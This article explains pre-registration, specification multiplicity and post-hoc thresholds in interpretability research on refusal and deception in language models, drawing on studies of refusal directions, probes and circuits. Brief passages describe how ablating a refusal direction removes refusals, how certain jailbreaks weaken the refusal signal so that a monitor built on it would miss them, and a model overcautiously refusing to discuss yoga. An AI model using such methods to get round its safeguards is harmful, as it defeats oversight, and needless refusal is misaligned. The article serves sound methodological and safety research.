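# Pre-registration and confirmatory thresholds in interpretability research on the safety behaviour of language models

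## Exploration, confirmation and the tools of interpretability research

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers who study the safety behaviour of language models look for the internal states and computations that produce behaviour such as refusing a dangerous request or deceiving a user. Pre-registration, a practice from medicine and psychology, means that researchers write down and date the plan for a test before its data exist, or at least before they examine them. Some interpretability researchers have recently adopted it, many of them in preprints from 2026, because their field makes it unusually easy to try many analyses and report the one that worked.

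*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as a loop. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms hypotheses about what the parts do, and tests them. If a hypothesis fails, the researcher improves it (or finds better parts) and tests again. This is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar object, but a hypothesis can pass a test by chance, and some hypothesis will if the loop is repeated enough times.

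### What researchers can see and change inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The running total is usually called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes it as a shared memory that all the layers read from and write to. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. Researchers identify an activation by its layer and token position, for instance layer 16 at the last token of the prompt.

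A model's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. They commonly compute one by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

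A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations rather than causes. For example, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a linear probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even in base models, before further training turns them into assistants with a stronger and more specific refusal mechanism.

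Researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state, to support causal claims. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes its answer. Ablation removes a whole component or the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on a harmless request and a harmful one, copy a single activation from the harmful run into the harmless run, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on something in the activation at that layer and position.

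A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Researchers often look for one by switching components off through patching and keeping those that matter. The size of the circuit depends on the threshold they choose. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), for example, counts the components needed to account for 90% of the model's prediction.

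Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries, called features or latents, from a much larger dictionary. It produces this dictionary without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the entries mean, whereas with a probe they name the property in advance.

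### The refusal direction and what became of it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about safety behaviour to come out of these methods. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every token position in the template text that follows the user's instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such positions yields 160 candidate directions. They scored the candidates on a smaller validation set by how strongly each one suppressed and induced refusal while leaving other behaviour unchanged, and kept the best one.

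Arditi and colleagues then tested the selected direction on prompts they had not used to select it. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They called the paper more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such a direction, and conceded that the direction's meaning was unclear, since it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

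Later work has challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as multidimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still influence each other when researchers intervene on one of them, so geometry alone does not show how many mechanisms there are.

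Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of the 11 had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. If 11 distinct directions all pass the steering test, passing it is weak evidence that a particular direction is *the* refusal direction. Ablation was better at telling the kinds of refusal apart. After the safety-derived direction was removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

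The claim also seems to fail outright on at least one model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the standard candidate coherently reversed just 4% of refusals on held-out requests. Another candidate removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the model's output incoherent. A coherence check excluded this candidate, which would otherwise have made the experiment look like a success.

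The word "refusal" has also caused problems, because models seem to encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two token positions in three chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. To test the difference causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "yes", whereas steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "no". *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found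 that the cosine between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that researchers can find a direction that strongly affects refusal in many open chat models. Such directions are still useful in research. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used them in *Risk and Refusal* to study how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They checked their directions on held-out instructions and compared each intervention with random directions of the same size.

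### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Arditi and colleagues' search through candidate directions is legitimate exploratory research. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, define exploratory research as work that looks for patterns in data and so generates hypotheses, often without a precise one at the start. Confirmatory research tests well-grounded hypotheses that the researchers stated beforehand, on data other than those that suggested them. Researchers are supposed to try different measures and settings when exploring, since this helps them find unexpected results, but a confirmatory test deliberately removes that freedom.

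In a confirmatory test of the refusal direction, researchers would fix the model, layer, token position, prompts, measure of refusal and comparison before running it. They would also fix the estimand, which is the exact quantity they want to learn, and the threshold the result must reach for the claim to count as supported. One study can contain both exploratory and confirmatory work. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) computed a refusal-related direction from 64 development scenes and froze it before the main analysis. It chose the layer on two development sets and confirmed the choice on another. Lange and colleagues see exploratory and confirmatory research as a continuum. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they argued that most published studies of statistical methods are essentially exploratory, including some that look confirmatory.

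The distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research goes back at least to 1956, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot argued that a significance test has its usual meaning only if the researcher has fixed the hypothesis and the analysis in advance. In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the most familiar violation of this rule HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher who does this finds something in the data and reports it as though they had predicted it. People can do this without intending to deceive, because a result seems obvious once they have seen it.

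Medicine had a related problem because sponsors could leave unwelcome trials unpublished. Public registries let readers see which trials had started, and from July 2005 the editors of leading medical journals refused to consider unregistered trials. Psychology took up registration after a run of failed replications. In 2012, Wagenmakers and colleagues argued for registering the analysis plan itself, so that readers could tell which part of a paper was purely confirmatory. In 2018, Nosek and colleagues made the case for preregistration across science, as a way to separate prediction from "postdiction". Researchers still disagree about how well the practice works.

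Registered reports extend pre-registration by having referees review the question and the plan before the researchers collect any data. The journal then promises to publish the results, whatever they are, provided the researchers keep to the plan. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013.

### A refusal rate, worked through

An invented example can introduce the statistical terms. Suppose a team wants to know whether adding a candidate direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. The team knows from many earlier runs that the model refuses 10% of such requests when they add a *random* direction of the same length. They then add the candidate direction, give the model 50 harmless requests, and count 10 refusals, compared with the 5 they would expect from a random direction.

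The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the candidate is no better than a random direction:

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.025$$

Many fields conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Nine refusals would have given a p-value of 0.058, so the threshold here is 10. A useless direction would reach that threshold by luck, producing a false positive, 2.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the candidate is useless, which would also depend on how plausible the candidate was to begin with.

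A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true rate. For 10 refusals in 50, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so the candidate might have tripled the refusal rate or hardly changed it.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If the candidate raises the refusal rate to 20%, a test with 50 requests will reach its threshold only 56% of the time, so failing to find the effect would be weak evidence against it. With 100 requests, the threshold becomes 16 refusals and power rises to 87%.

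All these figures assume a single direction chosen before the count. Suppose instead that the team screens 160 useless candidates, each on its own 50 requests, and reports the best. The chance that at least one reaches 10 refusals is $1-(1-0.0245)^{160}$, about 98%. Real candidates from neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 2.5%. It therefore matters that Arditi and colleagues evaluated their selected direction on other prompts.

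### What depends on the answer

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, and people have started to build such monitors. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness direction into a detector of unsafe requests that matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for this task. They also found that certain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. If a developer had taken the 2024 result to mean that the refusal direction measures harm, and had built a monitor on it, the monitor would tend to fail to flag those jailbreaks.

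Researchers can find it hard to see mistakes of this kind in their own studies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) evaluates how models handle requests written in various encodings, and its appendix describes an attempt, since withdrawn, to explain the results with a probe. A permutation test, which measures how often shuffled labels would do as well as the real ones, supported the probe on fourteen encodings. Only two of these passed a stricter screen, which compared the probe with a baseline where decoding was impossible. Anyone who used the permutation test alone to judge the model's safety would have trusted the probe on the other twelve.

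## How many defensible analyses one interpretability study contains

The verdict on that withdrawn probe depended on the choice of test. A study of refusal or deception involves many such choices, and researchers can usually defend several options for each. A specification is one complete set of these choices.

### The choices in a study of refusal

Researchers looking for a refusal direction begin with contrast prompts. They might compare harmful requests with harmless ones, or harmful requests the model refused with ones it answered. In a study of deception, they might compare honest answers with lies the model told under instruction, or with lies it told because lying helped it reach a goal. In either study, the two comparisons may give different directions.

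The researchers then choose a layer and a token position. They can extract the direction by subtracting mean activations, by training a probe and using its weights, or by optimisation. They can test the direction by adding it at some strength or by ablating it. If they ablate it, they must also choose an operator, which is a rule for what replaces the removed part, such as zero or the average over ordinary prompts.

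Researchers must also decide which answers count as refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" takes little computation and is repeatable, but it misses polite evasions. A second language model can detect these but makes other errors. The remaining choices include the metric, the random seed and the model.

The table multiplies out an invented example with a few options for each choice.

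| Choice | Options in the example | Number | Specifications so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast prompts | three sets of harmful and harmless requests | 3 | 3 |
| Layer | five layers near the middle | 5 | 15 |
| Token position | end of the request, end of the prompt | 2 | 30 |
| Extraction method | difference in means, probe weights | 2 | 60 |
| Intervention | steering at three strengths, two ablation operators | 5 | 300 |
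| Metric | change in refusal rate, share of answers that switch | 2 | 600 |
| Output judge | phrase search, second model | 2 | 1,200 |
| Seed | three | 3 | 3,600 |
| Model | three | 3 | 10,800 |

The example has only ten combinations of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues' method can yield 160, which would raise the total to 172,800 specifications. Many of these would give similar results, so the count alone doesn't measure how often defensible analyses disagree.

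### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called the underlying problem undisclosed flexibility. Researchers who are free to vary how they collect, analyse and report their data can present almost anything as statistically significant. Readers can't allow for this because they see only the analysis the researchers kept.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when researchers carry out only one analysis. Suppose a team predicts that some direction controls refusal. It plots the activations, sees that harmful and harmless prompts separate best at layer 14, tests a direction from that layer, and gets a p-value of 0.02. The team stated its hypothesis in advance and ran no other tests. But a different sample of prompts might have led it to test layer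 17 instead. The p-value is valid only if the team would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, so 0.02 is no longer the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance. Gelman and Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths.

One response is a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. Researchers run every specification they consider defensible and report all the results. This shows how much a conclusion depends on analysis choices, whereas pre-registration stops researchers from making those choices based on the results. Researchers can do both by registering the full set of specifications before running them.

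*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) includes a small demonstration that tests language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 specifications. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

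Cost used to limit this kind of search. Psychologists have to recruit and pay people for every new version of an experiment, but Vaccaro points out that another configuration of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies. Interpretability analyses vary more in how much compute they need. Once a team has stored a model's activations, trying another layer or extraction method takes almost no extra compute. Finding circuits can still take a lot. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) needed about 736 GPU-hours to find theirs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. AI agents that write and run analyses would presumably make the search easier still, because they also save the researcher's time, and nobody has to keep count of the analyses they try.

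### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time compared many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, and a probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment with some success.

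A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, so they are the easy case. The probe is harder to dismiss, because it really does predict the label. The researchers therefore compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised versions of the same network, in three experiments:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, though the gap grew in later layers.
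- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The raw word embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the random networks was clear.

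The words in a sentence carry much information about its sentiment and grammar, and much of this information remains after the sentence passes through random layers. A probe can therefore predict these properties better than chance without showing that the network has computed anything. The baseline is another analytic choice, and whether the sentiment experiment has a finding depends on it.

### 15,840 specifications of one circuit

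In the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often defensible analyses disagree about a circuit. The preprint starts from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of how those systems work. A provider might one day file a circuit as part of that documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

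The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

- seven discovery objectives, which score how much each connection matters
- seven ablation operators
- four kinds of corrupted prompt, which supply replacement activations for five of the seven operators
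- four metrics for evaluating the circuit
- three thresholds for accepting it
- two prompt variants
- five seeds, which select the prompts

The operators and corrupted prompts make $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations, so the full grid has $7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$ specifications. Mahale registered the grid and the decision rules before the main run. Every run with one of the seven discovery objectives crashed because of an error in the software library. Mahale left the library unchanged, since it was the instrument under test, and ran the other 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the acceptance threshold and 8,279 did not.

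A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model its components mostly lie (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements. If $N$ specifications produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

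The flip rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%). Mahale had registered 20% as the threshold for calling the statements unstable. Nine different statements occurred, so the rate could not have gone much above 89%. The most common statement described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and 41.1% of the specifications produced it, a figure called the modal share. The next most common, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers, which contradicts the first about where the model performs the task. Mahale proposed that a statement should be fit to file only if the modal share reaches a level set in advance. The most lenient registered level was 80%.

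Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the ablation operator alone lowered it to 70.1%, and fixing the seed alone hardly changed it.

Circuit size had a larger effect than any of the seven choices. Researchers don't set size directly. It follows from the acceptance threshold, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%). Much of the headline figure therefore reflects disagreement about how large the circuit is. But 27.1% probably understates the disagreement about location, because circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all produced the same statement and contributed no flips. Without them, the flip rate between circuits of equal size is about 45%, calculated from Mahale's counts.

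Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% and the random ones 42.3%, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model, though their advantage appears only at sizes of up to 200 connections. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits looked less consistent than random circuits of matching sizes, which had a flip rate of 67.7%. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's components, so it can produce only one statement.

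The study covers one task in one small model from 2019 and uses one software library. Comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications, because circuits almost always passed on that metric and usually failed on the others. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026. Researchers can't apply these figures to refusal or deception in a modern chat model and would have to measure the disagreement there.

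### One specification, different data

Even a researcher who keeps to one specification may find a different circuit with a different sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks: indirect object identification, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, each the same size as the original and drawn with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on every sample.

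Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over models and tasks, the overlap was 0.56 between bootstrap circuits and about 0.8 when they drew new datasets from the same source or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggested calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, which their own bootstrap average does not reach.

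Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact causal effect of each connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean, so a connection that matters a lot for one prompt may matter little for another. Researchers usually use a faster gradient-based approximation, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then keeps some connections and drops the rest, so small changes in the scores near the cut-off produce different circuits.

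Changing the method on fixed data could have a greater effect. Seven configurations were tried on the instruction-tuned Llama model, and each resulting circuit was compared with the most typical of the seven. On the date task, the lowest overlap was 0.086. On indirect object identification it was 0.071, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of inputs, so they were poor explanations to begin with. Six of the seven date circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, even though some of them had few connections in common.

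### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Different circuits can describe a model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If researchers set one node to zero, the other still produces the right answer. A circuit containing only A, one containing only B and one containing both therefore all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable. Researchers can tell the three circuits apart only with further tests, such as forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0.

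Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that something similar happens in real language models. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted using words of similar frequency.

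The differences between the circuits barely affected performance. A circuit extracted from one sample of words was 99–102% as accurate on another sample of the same frequency as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added the connections that appeared for only one frequency range to the core that all the circuits shared. This improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on the range the connections came from. They called the pattern "phantom specialization" and concluded that the search finds one of many equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

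If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, a high flip rate would mean only that different specifications had found different but equivalent circuits. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits will often agree just because both are usually right or both are often wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

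This is weaker evidence against equivalence than it looks. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, which is probably no better than picking one of the two names at random. Circuits with random outputs cannot agree beyond chance, whatever the model is doing. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that mostly kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The low kappa among Mahale's larger circuits, some of which were right about 95% of the time, is stronger evidence against equivalence.

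One of Bayat Makou and colleagues' own results has a similar weakness. In models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Average accuracy in those models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of examples at 88% accuracy and about 92% at 96% accuracy. The observed agreement is therefore close to what unrelated errors would produce, and the case for equivalence depends on the transfer tests.

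Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly changed the input words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method as well, so both could be right about their own circuits. How much their disagreement matters depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a given set of connections is enough to produce a behaviour, finding other sets that are also enough doesn't contradict the claim. But a claim that the behaviour happens in the late layers conflicts with an equally defensible analysis that places it in the early ones.

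## Why thresholds written after the results are unreliable

Researchers who can analyse one experiment in thousands of defensible ways also have to decide what result would support their claim. If they decide after seeing the results, they can make three different mistakes:

- They can pick the best of many results and judge it as if it were the only one.
- They can pick the cutoff that divides their data most favourably. A cutoff, unlike a threshold, sorts observations into groups, for instance by counting any answer with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less as a low-confidence answer.
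- They can put the threshold just below the value they observed.

Three practices look much the same to readers of the finished paper, who see a result that clears a threshold, but they cause different problems. Picking the best result exaggerates the effect. Picking the best cutoff also exaggerates it, and other data probably won't reproduce that cutoff. Setting the threshold just below the observed value doesn't necessarily bias the estimate, but it makes the verdict uninformative because the result was certain to pass.

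### The best of twenty layers

Suppose a team adds a candidate direction at each of 20 layers and measures the change in the model's refusal rate, but the direction has no effect at any layer. Each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 percentage points, and the errors at different layers are independent.

The average layer will show roughly no change, but the team will look at the best one. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average, so the best layer will show a change of about $5 \times 1.87 \approx 9.3$ points.

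Now suppose the team decides that 8 points counts as a real effect. A single useless layer reaches 8 points, which is 1.6 standard errors above zero, with probability 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 reaches it is

$$1-(1-0.0548)^{20} \approx 0.68$$

If the team then tests the winning layer on fresh prompts, that single useless layer has a 5.5% chance of passing. The 8-point threshold is therefore fairly strict on fresh prompts but very weak on the discovery data used to pick the layer.

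In practice, errors at different layers aren't independent, because a team would normally use the same prompts at every layer. A lucky sample of prompts therefore helps many layers at once. If the errors at every pair of layers have correlation $\rho$, the best layer's average shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent layers.

| Correlation between layers | Average of the best layer, discovery prompts | Chance that some layer reaches 8 points, discovery prompts | Chance that the chosen layer reaches 8 points, fresh prompts |
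|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 points | 68% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 points | 36% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 points | 15% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0 points | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Correlation between layers makes false positives less likely, but more convincing when they occur. At a correlation of 0.9, if one layer shows 9 points by luck, the others will show 8.1 on average. The team would see a band of layers above the threshold and might take their agreement as confirmation.

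The winning layer's fall from 9.3 points to zero is an extreme case of regression to the mean. Francis Galton described this in 1886, when he found that the children of unusually tall parents tended to be closer to average height than their parents were. An extreme measurement usually reflects both a real effect and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

Real effects shrink as well. Suppose the true effects vary between layers around an average of zero, with a standard deviation $\tau$, and the chance errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow normal distributions, then

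$$\text{expected true effect} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{observed effect}$$

If the true effects of 20 independent layers and the measurement noise are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best layer's measured effect averages 13.2 points, but its true effect averages only 6.6. A team that measured 13.2 might register 12 points as the threshold for a fresh test, thinking this left a margin. The chosen layer would then fail about 80% of the time, even though it usually has a real effect. A threshold taken from the winning result is therefore too strict for a fresh test, as well as being too easy to meet with the original data.

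### A threshold the result could not miss

A threshold written after the results can be meaningless even if the team didn't select which result to report. Suppose a team tests one layer once and finds a change of 6.2 points, which is an unbiased estimate. It then writes that it regards changes of 6 points or more as meaningful, but it would have written 4 if the estimate had been 4.1. A direction with no real effect would produce a change of at least 6.2 points about 11% of the time, which many fields wouldn't accept as significant, yet the paper reports that the result passed its threshold.

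The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. In the example of 20 independent layers, a useless direction would fail a test of the chosen layer on fresh prompts 94.5% of the time. It would fail a search for any layer above 8 points in the discovery data 32% of the time. If the team always placed the threshold just below the observed value, a useless direction would never fail, so meeting that threshold would not support the claim.

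A reader can't judge how severe a test was from its threshold alone, because severity depends on the whole procedure. Statisticians object to choosing a significance level after seeing the data for much the same reason. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommended that machine learning researchers state falsifiable predictions before an experiment, partly to prevent "moving goalposts".

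### Cutoffs that divide the data best

By the 1990s, cancer researchers had measured how much choosing cutoffs from the data distorts results. Many of them studied whether a tumour measurement, such as the S-phase fraction (the share of tumour cells copying their DNA), predicts how long patients survive. A common method was to try every value as a cutoff, compare the survival of patients above and below it, and report the cutoff with the smallest p-value as "optimal".

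Altman, Lausen, Sauerbrei and Schumacher warned in 1994 against using the results to choose an "optimal" cutpoint. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, wrote that this method produces false positives around 40% of the time instead of 5%, and that a reported p-value of 0.002 is equivalent to a genuine 0.05. He found three then-recent papers in a single journal that had used, or probably used, the method. One reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers, which became 0.29 and 0.06 after correction.

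Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated a marker with no connection to survival, so any significant cutoff was a false positive. With 300 patients, they found a significant cutoff in 37% of simulations when they tried 50 cutoffs and in 43% when they tried 300. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 92%. The simulated rates are lower because moving a cutoff slightly reassigns only a few patients, so neighbouring cutoffs give similar results, as neighbouring layers of a language model do.

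Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, worked through a real case with 109 breast cancer patients in Freiburg. The best cutoff for the S-phase fraction was 10.7%, with a p-value of 0.007. Patients above it appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of relapse, death or another such event (95% interval 1.27 to 4.43). The corrected p-value comes from an approximate formula:

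$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \varphi(z)\left(z-\frac{1}{z}\right)\log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{4\,\varphi(z)}{z}$$

Here $z$ is the normal score that corresponds to the smallest p-value, $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at that score, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of patients at each end of the range where the researchers don't allow a cutoff. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a smallest p-value of 0.007, $z$ is about 2.70 and the corrected p-value is 0.123, so the apparently strong result is no longer significant.

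Holländer and colleagues then shuffled the S-phase values among the patients, to remove any real connection with survival, and repeated the search 100 times. The search gave a significant result 44 times. The correction reduced this to 5, as it should. Confidence intervals didn't solve the problem. Of the 100 ordinary 95% intervals, 39 excluded the true value, because they were calculated as though the cutoff had been known in advance.

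Diagnostic tests also tend to look more accurate than they are when researchers choose the cutoff using the same data they use to measure accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, simulated studies that chose the cutoff with the highest sum of the two. When the true value of both was 84%, studies with 40 participants estimated them at about 90%, and studies with 200 participants at 86%. An interpretability researcher who sets the cutoff for a deception probe on 40 labelled conversations, and reports its accuracy on the same 40, will probably overestimate that accuracy too.

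Larger samples reduce this exaggeration because they reduce the chance errors behind it, but they don't reduce the false-positive rate of the smallest-p-value method. Polley and Dignam found that this rate hardly changed between 100 and 500 patients. A p-value already takes sample size into account, so picking the smallest of many is just as misleading in a large study.

Cutoffs chosen from the results are also unstable. Polley and Dignam report that published "optimal" cutoffs for the S-phase fraction in breast cancer range from 2.6 to 15.0. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs* (2021) reports that the best cutoff on a postnatal depression questionnaire ranged from 5 to 17 points across repeated samples of 100 people from a database of 13,255. Even the direction of an effect can change. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a gene in brain tumours, the best cutoff made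 high activity of the gene look harmful in two groups of patients and protective in a third, though none of the three results was significant after correction.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a cutoff without looking at the outcome. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, accepted groupings that researchers specify without examining the data, such as a split at the median. The median depends on a marker's values, but not on which patients died. Researchers can still explore other cutoffs afterwards. *Associations Between Serum Bone Biomarkers in Early Breast Cancer* reports a pre-specified cutoff of 70 for one marker. A later search put the best value at about 64, but the researchers kept 70 and reported the search as a check.

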